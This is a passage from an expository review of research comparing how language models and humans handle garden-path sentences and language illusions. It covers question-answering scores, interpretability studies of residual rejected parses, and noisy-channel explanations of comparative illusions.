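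Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, separated three possible sources of the error. They compared sentences like the one about the man and the deer with three kinds that should be easier:

| Possible source | What should make it easier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | The main clause comes first | The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted. |
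| Plausibility | The noun is an unlikely object | While the man hunted the child ran into the woods. |
| A verb that implies an object | The verb is complete without one | While the boy washed the dog barked loudly. |

Each human participant saw a single test sentence, one word every half-second, and answered one question. They were right 95.4% of the time when asked about the main clause ("Did the deer run into the woods?") but only 37.0% of the time when asked whether the man hunted the deer. All three factors affected their answers, and plausibility mattered more than the order of the clauses.

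For plausible objects, the order made little difference. According to the team's later paper, people were right 13.3% of the time after the garden-path sentence and 19.1% of the time after the reversed one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. So about four in five answers were wrong even without a garden path (a few may just have been late, since answers that took over five seconds counted as errors). Most of the errors on these sentences must therefore come from plausible inference. The garden path had a larger effect with verbs like "washed", where the grammar makes "no" the right answer, and this is better evidence that the rejected reading lingers.

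The models came from the GPT, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and OLMo families. Most of the larger ones responded to the three factors as people did. Larger models also matched people more closely on which individual sentences were hard. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%, and Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters averaged 74%.

The answer to a question about hunting doesn't show whether a model misread the sentence or made an inference, so Amouyal and colleagues also asked the models to split each sentence in two. The right answer is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all the models did this correctly for more than 90% of the reversed sentences, and every model did worse on the garden-path ones. Since both orders invite the same inference, these errors point to a mistaken structure. The comparison is not quite even, because in the reversed sentence a model can cut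 at "while". But a model that has trouble finding the boundary in the garden-path sentence is having trouble with that sentence's grammar. The image generator DALL-E 3 made a similar mistake, drawing a boy washing a dog for "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly".

### Where stronger models part from people

In October 2025 the same team published *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), a broader comparison of 31 models on seven difficult structures, four of them garden paths. In it, GPT-5, with its reasoning effort set to low, was right 46.8% of the time on garden paths and 93.7% on the other structures. People scored 25.8% and 32.4%.

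Models differed most from people on sentences that strain memory. For doubly nested clauses, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", people were right 32.3% of the time and GPT-5 98%. When two similar nouns were easy to confuse, as in "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", people scored 36.9% and GPT-5 100%. Amouyal and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, that models have an advantage when a sentence strains memory but not when they must discard an interpretation.

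The control sentences complicate that explanation. These are GPT-5's scores at low effort, with the change at high effort:

| Garden-path sentence | Question | Garden path | Control | Change in garden-path score at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? | 32% | 27% | +55 points |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? | 45% | 53% | +47 points |
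| The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? | 45% | 80% | +36 points |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? | 65% | 98% | +29 points |

The last two rows show a large garden-path effect. The first shows none, because GPT-5 did slightly worse when the clauses were reversed. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 also did worse, by 12 and 13 points. Amouyal and colleagues describe such models as too strong to show the human pattern, meaning that they do equally well on both versions, but GPT-5's scores of 32% and 27% are both poor. GPT-5 probably inferred that the man hunted the deer, whichever clause came first. In the second row, the answer scored as correct is "no", yet someone who saw that the lights were off has arguably seen the lights. The average of 46.8% therefore overstates how often the grammar misled GPT-5.

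High reasoning effort brought GPT-5's average across all seven structures to 88.9%. Reasoning also helped o3, but it often made the smaller Qwen and DeepSeek models worse on garden paths. GPT-5 may have used the extra reasoning to work out the grammar, or it may have taken the question more literally and avoided inferring anything. The scores alone do not distinguish these two explanations.

### Features for both readings

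Researchers have to look inside a model to see whether it represents the rejected reading at all. Hanna and Mueller (2024) did this in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* with sparse autoencoders, small networks that redescribe a model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. A feature is often easier to interpret than a single unit of the original network because it tends to respond to one kind of thing.

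Hanna and Mueller gave Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". Here "the bill" is the object of "signed" if a comma comes next, and the subject of a new clause if "was" comes next. They looked for the features that most influenced the difference between the probabilities of these two continuations, and found 65 for this type of sentence.

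Many features in the lower layers only detected particular words. One responded to "the" and affected the prediction, even though "the" favours neither reading. In the upper layers, some features detected subjects, objects or the ends of subordinate clauses. When Hanna and Mueller turned the subject features up and the object features off at "bill", and adjusted the clause-ending features to match, the model switched its preference from the comma to "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. So the model uses grammatical features here, alongside cues unrelated to grammar.

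Features for both readings were active at the same time. Separate probes also gave both structures a substantial probability in nearly every layer. This supports the view that the model weighs competing analyses. However, the selected features reproduced the model's preference poorly, and a full account of its behaviour would need hundreds more.

Pythia-70M could not answer questions about the sentences, so Hanna and Mueller used Gemma 2 2B. It answered 71% of the questions correctly for sentences like the one about the politician and 83% for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song was too long". Guessing would give 50%. They expected the features that had shaped its predictions to shape its answers too, but the two sets of features overlapped by 0.2% for the politician type and not at all for the guitarist type.

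The method may explain some of this gap, because it compares only the most influential features and the two tasks have different outputs. But a direct test gave the same result, as turning the subject and object features up or down made little difference to Gemma's answers. The features that mattered most mainly promoted "yes" or "no", and many of those for "yes" responded to phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course". The model was not repairing its first analysis, and Hanna and Mueller found no evidence that it was building a new one. A wrong answer to "Did the politician sign the bill?" is therefore weak evidence about how a model analysed the sentence.

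### A trace in the next sentence

People also sometimes reuse the structure of the rejected reading in a new sentence, which researchers can detect without asking a question about the first. In a 2006 experiment by Roger van Gompel and colleagues, participants read a garden-path sentence and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They gave "washed" an object 33.6% of the time, compared with 29.1% when a comma had prevented the garden path.

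Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, looked for this effect in 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. The question is especially relevant to these models because they process text from left to right and compute each word's internal state only once. The state of "the deer" already reflects its role as the object of "hunted", and it does not change when "ran" arrives. The model can use that state when it processes later words, but it can also use the states of "ran into the woods", which came after the correction.

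Models such as BERT and RoBERTa use the words on both sides of each word, so they can revise the states of earlier words when a new word is added, which none of the models Ding tested can do. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, recomputed RoBERTa's states as they added each word of a garden-path sentence, and found that the states of earlier words shifted near the disambiguating word and then recovered. Baitalik and Datta (2026), in *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, found that the disambiguating word disrupted GPT-2 more than it did models of the BERT type, although the two kinds of model require different measures.

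Ding put a garden-path sentence before an unrelated one and measured how strongly the model preferred to give the next verb an object:

L = log P(While the nurse washed the baby,) − log P(While the nurse washed, the baby)

The two strings differ only in the position of the comma. A higher L means a stronger preference for the baby as the one being washed.

Comparing L after a garden-path sentence with L after the same sentence with a comma would not be enough. A model might conclude that this writer leaves out commas, which also raises L. Changing the verb instead of the comma would raise a different problem, since "hunted" may encourage objects more than "slept" does. Ding therefore used four versions. The values of L here are invented:

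| Preceding sentence | L |
|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 1.6 |
| While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | 0.5 |
| While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | 0.6 |
| While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | 0.2 |

residue = (1.6 − 0.5) − (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.7

The punctuation is the same within each pair of brackets, so any effect of a habit of leaving out commas cancels out. Subtracting the second pair removes the ordinary difference between the verbs. The remaining effect requires both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object, the conditions under which a reader would build the object analysis and then have to abandon it.

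In the main set of 93 sentences, the residue was positive in all 22 models tested and averaged 0.72 nats, enough to double the odds of an object. To judge its size, Ding replaced the garden-path sentence with "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the man does hunt the deer. The residue was 76% as large as the effect of this true object. On 48 sentences that Ding had held back until the analysis was fixed, the residue was smaller (a median of 0.36 nats) but still positive in every model. It was larger on Christianson's own sentences (1.05 nats). When 12 of the models wrote their own continuations, the residue raised the share of continuations with an object by an average of 5 percentage points.

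Two further versions of the sentence tested simpler explanations for the residue. "While the man hunted they ran into the woods" also lacks a comma, but "they" cannot be an object. If the residue came only from the missing comma, this sentence should have had the same effect as the garden path. Its effect was much smaller, and the difference was about two-thirds the size of the main residue. "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" contains the words "hunted the deer", but the passive rules out the deer as an object. In the median model, its residue was only 12% as large as the main one, but it reached 45% in Llama 3.1 70B and more than half in two versions of Qwen2.5 7B. Those models seem to respond partly to "hunted the deer" in isolation, as Tabor's readers did to "the player tossed a frisbee".

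### An opposing adaptation

Ding also measured the surprisal of "cried" in "While the nurse washed the baby cried". If the abandoned analysis were the only influence, an earlier garden path should strengthen the model's prediction of an object, and so raise the surprisal of "cried". The average effect was close to zero, and in four models the earlier garden path significantly lowered surprisal.

This is probably because the garden path has two opposing effects. It leaves some of the object analysis in place, but it also gives the model an example of a sentence in which a noun that looks like an object begins a new clause. The model can learn from that example and predict the next such sentence better.

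The residue should be larger when the model more strongly expected an object after "hunted", and the adaptation should be larger when "ran" was more surprising. Across the main set, a stronger expectation of an object increased surprise at the later garden path in all 22 models, and a more surprising "ran" reduced it in 21. Ding then kept the beginning of each sentence fixed and varied the continuation. More surprising continuations reduced the effect in all three models that had shown the relation before, and made little difference in the two that had not.

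Some predictions failed. In the held-back sentences, a stronger expectation of an object increased later surprise in only 6 of 15 models. Adding a preceding sentence, such as one saying that the man had been tracking the deer, did not reliably strengthen the object analysis. The case for two separate effects therefore rests mainly on a more direct test.

### Replacing the states of "the deer"

This test was activation patching, in which a researcher replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity from another text. Ding took the states of "the deer" from the version with a comma, where the deer is already a subject, and put them into the garden-path sentence. The model then processed the next sentence as usual. In a separate run, Ding replaced the states of "ran into the woods" instead. The table gives the share of the residue that was left for six of the nine models:

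| Model | "the deer" replaced | "ran into the woods" replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 65% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 28% | 103% |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 71% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1% | 194% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 189% |

Replacing the states of "the deer" almost eliminated the residue in the two largest models, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that about a fifth of it remained. Replacing those of the main clause nearly doubled the residue in the same models, presumably because it removed the opposing adaptation. The surprise at "cried" fits this explanation, since it fell in all nine models when "the deer" was replaced and rose in all nine when the main clause was.

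The replacement could have had its effect simply by disturbing the network. Ding tested this in seven models by inserting states of "the deer" from another text in which it was still the object of "hunted". Between 70% and 111% of the residue remained, so the effect depended on the role that the states encoded. But Ding could not reduce that role to a single direction in the network's activity. Shifting the states along one such direction removed more of the residue than random shifts did in only three of seven models.

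A statement can also persist after it is corrected. After "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", eight of nine models still gave Thursday more weight than they did when the first sentence was about a dinner. But in six of the nine, the old value reached the answer through later words, including the correction itself, rather than directly from where it first appeared. Rejected information can therefore persist in a model in more than one way.

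### Why the human result reverses

If Ding had copied the human experiment, the models would have appeared to do the opposite of people. Llama 3.1 70B gave the verb an object 17.6 percentage points less often after a garden path than after the same sentence with a comma. The difference was significantly negative in seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models that wrote continuations, and reliably positive in only four of all 12 models.

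The models were copying the sentence they had just read. After a garden path, up to 29% of their continuations were garden paths themselves, such as "While the nurse washed the baby cried". "Washed" has no object there, so each copy lowers the count of continuations with an object. This can reverse the result. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 100 continuations have an object after the comma version. After the garden path, 29 are copies and 60% of the other 71 have an object. The total falls from 50 to about 43, even though objects have become more common among the continuations that are not copies.

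Without the copies, the difference was positive in all 12 models, with a median of 10 points. Excluding continuations based on their content can distort a comparison, so the four-version contrast is better evidence. It supported the same conclusion. Van Gompel's participants completed the fragments aloud, so they had no commas to leave out. A test that is fair to people can therefore give misleading results when a model completes it in writing.

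### What the residue is evidence for

A shallow rule can't easily explain why the rejected reading continues to influence the models. A rule that made any noun after a verb its object would treat "hunted the deer" the same way in active and passive sentences, and most of the models did not. A system that settled for such a rule would also never form a corrected analysis, but these models adapted to the corrected structure even while the rejected one still influenced them.

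This resembles the competing structures that Slattery and colleagues propose for people, but the causes may differ. People may fail to erase an old analysis, while a model that processes text from left to right is unable to erase it because it cannot change the state of a word it has already processed.

The residue also does not explain why models wrongly answer yes when asked whether the man hunted the deer. Ding tested ten models on Christianson's sentences, and the sentences that left a larger residue were no more likely to produce a wrong yes. Both measures were reliable, so noise does not explain the lack of a relationship. This agrees with Hanna and Mueller's finding that Gemma's answers depended little on its earlier grammatical features.

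Ding's method of keeping the beginning of a garden path the same and varying only its continuation would also work with people. A more surprising continuation should make the next garden path easier to read if people learn from the error, but should make no difference if they reuse the rejected structure because it is still active. Nobody has yet reported this experiment.

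## Language illusions: do models accept what people accept?

Garden-path sentences are grammatical but hard to understand. Language illusions are the reverse, because people accept them at first reading although something is wrong with them. Researchers have tried three in particular on language models:

| Illusion | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | More people have been to Russia than I have. | "More people" needs a second number to compare with, and "I have" does not supply one. |
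| Depth-charge | No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Literally, we should ignore all head injuries, even trivial ones. |
| "Ever" | The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear. | The "no" is in the wrong clause. |

The comparative sentence falls apart when written out in full: "More people have been to Russia than I have been to Russia."

Paape's *When Transformer models are more compositional than humans* explains the depth-charge sentence, "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", by comparing it with "No missile is too small to be banned". The missile sentence means that we should ban even the smallest missiles, so by the same grammar the depth-charge sentence means that we should ignore even the most trivial head injuries. Nearly everyone takes it as a warning not to ignore them. When asked to complete "No head injury is too trivial to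 be", people supply "ignored" or something similar about 80% of the time.

"Ever" normally needs a negative that applies to its own clause. "No hunter who the villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear" is grammatical because "no hunter" makes the main clause negative. "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear" is ungrammatical because "no villager" affects only the relative clause.

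The comparative and depth-charge illusions are strong even when people have plenty of time, whereas the "ever" illusion appears mainly when people judge quickly or read word by word. In Paape's 2024 experiment, which had no time limit, participants treated the "ever" sentences much like plainly ungrammatical ones but hardly distinguished depth-charge sentences from correct ones.

A reader who worked out the grammar and judged only by that would reject all three sentences. A reader who only checked for a "no" somewhere before "ever" would accept the sentence about the hunter, and one who inferred what the writer meant might accept all three.

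### Four models in 2023

*Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 32 items per illusion. Each item included an acceptable control, such as "Some head injury is too severe to be ignored", and an unacceptable one, such as "Some head injury is too trivial to be ignored". The study counted a model as fooled if it assigned significantly lower surprisal to the illusion than to the unacceptable control.

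They measured this in two ways. One was the surprisal of a critical word, such as "ignored" or "ever". The other was the perplexity of the whole sentence:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per word, in bits)

| Illusion | Fooled, by surprisal | Fooled, by perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | none | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Depth-charge | RoBERTa, GPT-3 | none |
| "Ever" | all four | none |

Zhang and colleagues tentatively concluded that illusions about structure fool models more easily than illusions about meaning. But that is true only for surprisal, not perplexity, and they could not explain why the two measures disagreed. One likely reason is that perplexity averages over the whole sentence, which reduces the effect of a single word. The sentence about the hunter has 14 words, so making "ever" 2 bits less surprising lowers the average surprisal by only 0.14 bits. Replacing "the villager"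 with "no villager" could easily cancel that, because "no" is less expected there.

The models did not reliably analyse sentences literally either. "No head injury is too trivial to not be ignored" is a clumsy but sensible way of saying that none is too trivial to be treated. All four models preferred the implausible counterparts of such sentences. Measured by surprisal, all four also accepted "ever" after "never" in a relative clause, a construction that does not fool people. "Did not" and "didn't" had no such effect on surprisal, so the models seem to have responded to particular words rather than to negation in general.

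### "Ever" and depth-charge sentences in larger models

In *What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions*, Paape (2026) objects to measuring the probability of a single word, because a model may give "ignored" a higher probability in one sentence than in another and still give "noticed" a far higher probability than "ignored" in both. He collected each model's 50 most probable three-token continuations of a sentence opening, grouped them by meaning, and compared the groups' total probabilities. He used Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text.

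For the "ever" illusion, he compared these openings:

- No shareholders that the executives misled have …
- The shareholders that no executives misled have …
- The shareholders that the executives misled have …

Only the opening with "No shareholders" allows words like "ever" or "any". The smallest model predicted such words most strongly after "no executives", probably because that "no" is closer to the end of the opening. Nobody has observed this mistake in people. The second-smallest model showed the human pattern, predicting these words most strongly after "No shareholders" and next most strongly after "no executives". The illusion faded in larger models and was absent in the largest.

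The depth-charge illusion showed the opposite pattern. After "No detail is too small to be", the smaller models favoured words like "noticed", which fit the literal meaning. Larger models shifted towards words like "ignored", but the 12-billion-parameter model still showed the illusion only partially. People overwhelmingly choose "ignored".

Amouyal and colleagues tested the depth-charge illusion with questions. After the sentence about head injuries they asked "Can you ignore head injuries?", to which the literal answer is yes. People gave the literal answer to only 28% of such questions. The control sentences were just as absurd but had no such illusion, as in "Every head injury is severe enough to be ignored":

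| Model | Depth-charge | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 99% |
| o3 (low reasoning effort) | 64% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (low reasoning effort) | 83% | 94% |

GPT-4o fell for the illusion almost as often as people did. It usually accepted the absurd control, so its errors were not simply refusals to say that anyone can ignore a head injury. GPT-5 mostly avoided the illusion, and more reasoning barely changed its score. Llama scored 80%, but it did no better on the easier control, so a tendency to answer yes could explain both scores.

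The 2023 conclusion has therefore not held up. Larger Pythia models were less susceptible to the structural illusion but more susceptible to the one about meaning, and GPT-4o misinterpreted the depth-charge sentence about as often as people do. Stronger OpenAI models did so less often, though their results are not directly comparable with Pythia's because they answered questions instead of completing sentences.

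### Does an illusion in a model rule out inference in people?

Paape also uses his results to draw a conclusion about human readers. He considers it very unlikely that a model trained only to predict words can reason about a writer's mistakes. If such a model shows the illusion anyway, that reasoning may not be needed to explain the illusion in people either.

The argument is weaker than it sounds, because noisy-channel inference need not be deliberate reasoning. Text on the internet contains many slips, and a model that learned how writers continue after a slip could behave as if it had corrected it, without representing the writer. Showing that a model cannot reason about other minds would therefore not rule this out.

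Paape's explanation combines shallow processing with a stored pattern. Some linguists think English speakers have learned "No X is too Y to Z" as a fixed expression in which the last verb counts as negated, whatever the individual words imply. This would explain why people defend the depth-charge sentence even after someone points out the problem, and why larger models, which can store more rare expressions, are more susceptible. But larger models also predicted more words like "ignored" after "This detail is not too small to be", which does not fit the pattern. They may be mishandling the combination of a negative and "too" more generally.

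### Comparative illusions in newer models

Cong and Rayz (2025), in *Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rate sentences from 1 to 7 and compared its ratings with approximate averages from an earlier human experiment:

| Sentence | GPT-4o-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| More Brazilians made sandwiches than Americans did. (correct) | 5.55 | 6.5 |
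| More Brazilians made sandwiches than the Americans did. | 5.50 | 5.5 |
| More Brazilians made sandwiches than the American did. | 5.10 | 4.5 |

The model ranked the sentences in the same order as people did, but its ratings for them barely differed, although it gave plainly unacceptable sentences an average of only 3.05. It also tended to give higher ratings when it could produce a simple paraphrase. Cong and Rayz interpret this as good-enough processing and report no solid evidence of rational inference. But a noisy-channel reader would produce the same order, because deleting "the" corrects the sentence about "the Americans", while the one about "the American" also needs a plural ending. Surprisal did not reliably reproduce the human order, so the result again depended on the method.

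Reasoning does not always remove the illusion. *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, at high reasoning effort, on two such sentences, and the model accepted both. One was "More women have finished university than he has". People usually find a comparative illusion less convincing when the event happens only once, because they cannot take "more" to mean "more often". The model may therefore have been more lenient than people would be, but two sentences are too few to tell.

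*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote much longer chains of reasoning for prompts containing comparative illusions, such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did", than for controls ending in "than boys did". People also read comparative illusions more slowly than their controls. The longer chains suggest that the model had more difficulty with the illusions, but do not show whether it accepted them.

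### Predicting how strong an illusion will be

If people accept comparative illusions because they infer a sensible message, a sentence with more likely corrections should be more convincing. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (November 2025) tests this prediction in people, using language models as measurement tools.

First, 494 people rated how natural the sentences sounded. They rated "More students have been to Russia than I have" as highly as its acceptable control, "Many students have been to Russia more than I have". The version with "we" was rated slightly lower. Among the versions with nouns, "than the teachers have" was rated somewhat lower than its control, and "than the teacher has" was rated much lower than its control.

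Another 199 people edited the sentences to make sense, changing as little as possible. The researchers judged about 83% of the 5,970 responses plausible. The most common correction moved "more" so that the sentence compared how often people did something, as in "Students have been to Russia more than I have". Other corrections compared numbers of people, and in a few, the second person mentioned had not done it at all.

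The researchers scored each plausible correction with a version of the noisy-channel formula:

score = P(correction) × e^(−edits) / P(original sentence)

Both probabilities came from a language model, either GPT-2 or Meta's 1.3-billion-parameter OPT. "Edits" is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, where each change adds, deletes or replaces a word, or swaps two neighbouring words. Each extra edit divides the score by about 2.7, so a correction four edits away has to be about 7.4 times as probable as one two edits away to get the same score.

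The average score of a sentence's corrections predicted how acceptable people found it. With GPT-2, this effect was about three times as large as the effect of the sentence's own probability, adjusted for length and word frequency. The effect remained after the analysis controlled for that probability, the rating of the control sentence and the order of presentation. OPT gave similar results, as did ratings from an earlier experiment.

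The average score across corrections worked better than the best correction's score alone. Readers may weigh several possible messages at once, or different readers may settle on different ones. But the cause may also be the crude error model, which treats every edit as equally likely. For many sentences, that model gave the highest score to adding a second "more", as in "More novelists have loved alcohol more than the movie stars have", a correction people seldom made.

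This is fairly strong evidence for noisy-channel inference, because the researchers fixed the penalty for each edit in advance instead of adjusting it to fit the ratings. The corrections are less independent of the theory, because the researchers told participants to change as little as possible, and a reminder that "more" can compare either numbers or frequencies may have suggested particular corrections.

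The result does not rule out shallow heuristics. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* suggests that good-enough heuristics may be part of how readers approximate the ideal inference. The two theories still differ because the Bayesian account predicts that readers would accept the sentence even with unlimited effort. No good-enough theory yet predicts the differences between versions of the sentence.

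### When a model is not fooled

A model that resists an illusion may have analysed the sentence accurately, or it may have missed the message that misleads people. Paape suggests that the smaller Pythia models continue "No detail is too small to be" with "noticed" because they respond only to "too small to be". Their answer fits the literal meaning of the whole sentence, but they have not worked out what "no" contributes. A larger model that does take "no" into account can therefore look worse.

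The "ever" illusion is easier to interpret. The larger Pythia models still predicted "ever" after "No shareholders", so they still responded to "no" but had become better at distinguishing a "no" in the main clause from one in the relative clause. Rejecting the faulty sentence loses little, because "ever" adds almost nothing to its message.

The depth-charge sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" literally says that head injuries can be ignored, but its writer almost certainly wants readers to take them seriously. A model that gives only the literal meaning has misunderstood the writer. GPT-5's high score on the control makes it more plausible that it really followed the grammar, but Amouyal and colleagues scored the literal answer as correct, so their test cannot show whether GPT-5 also recognised the warning. A better test would ask separately what the sentence literally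 says and what the writer probably meant. A model that can both follow the grammar and recognise the message would give the literal meaning first and then the warning. One that only follows the grammar would give the literal meaning both times, and one that is fooled would give the warning both times.
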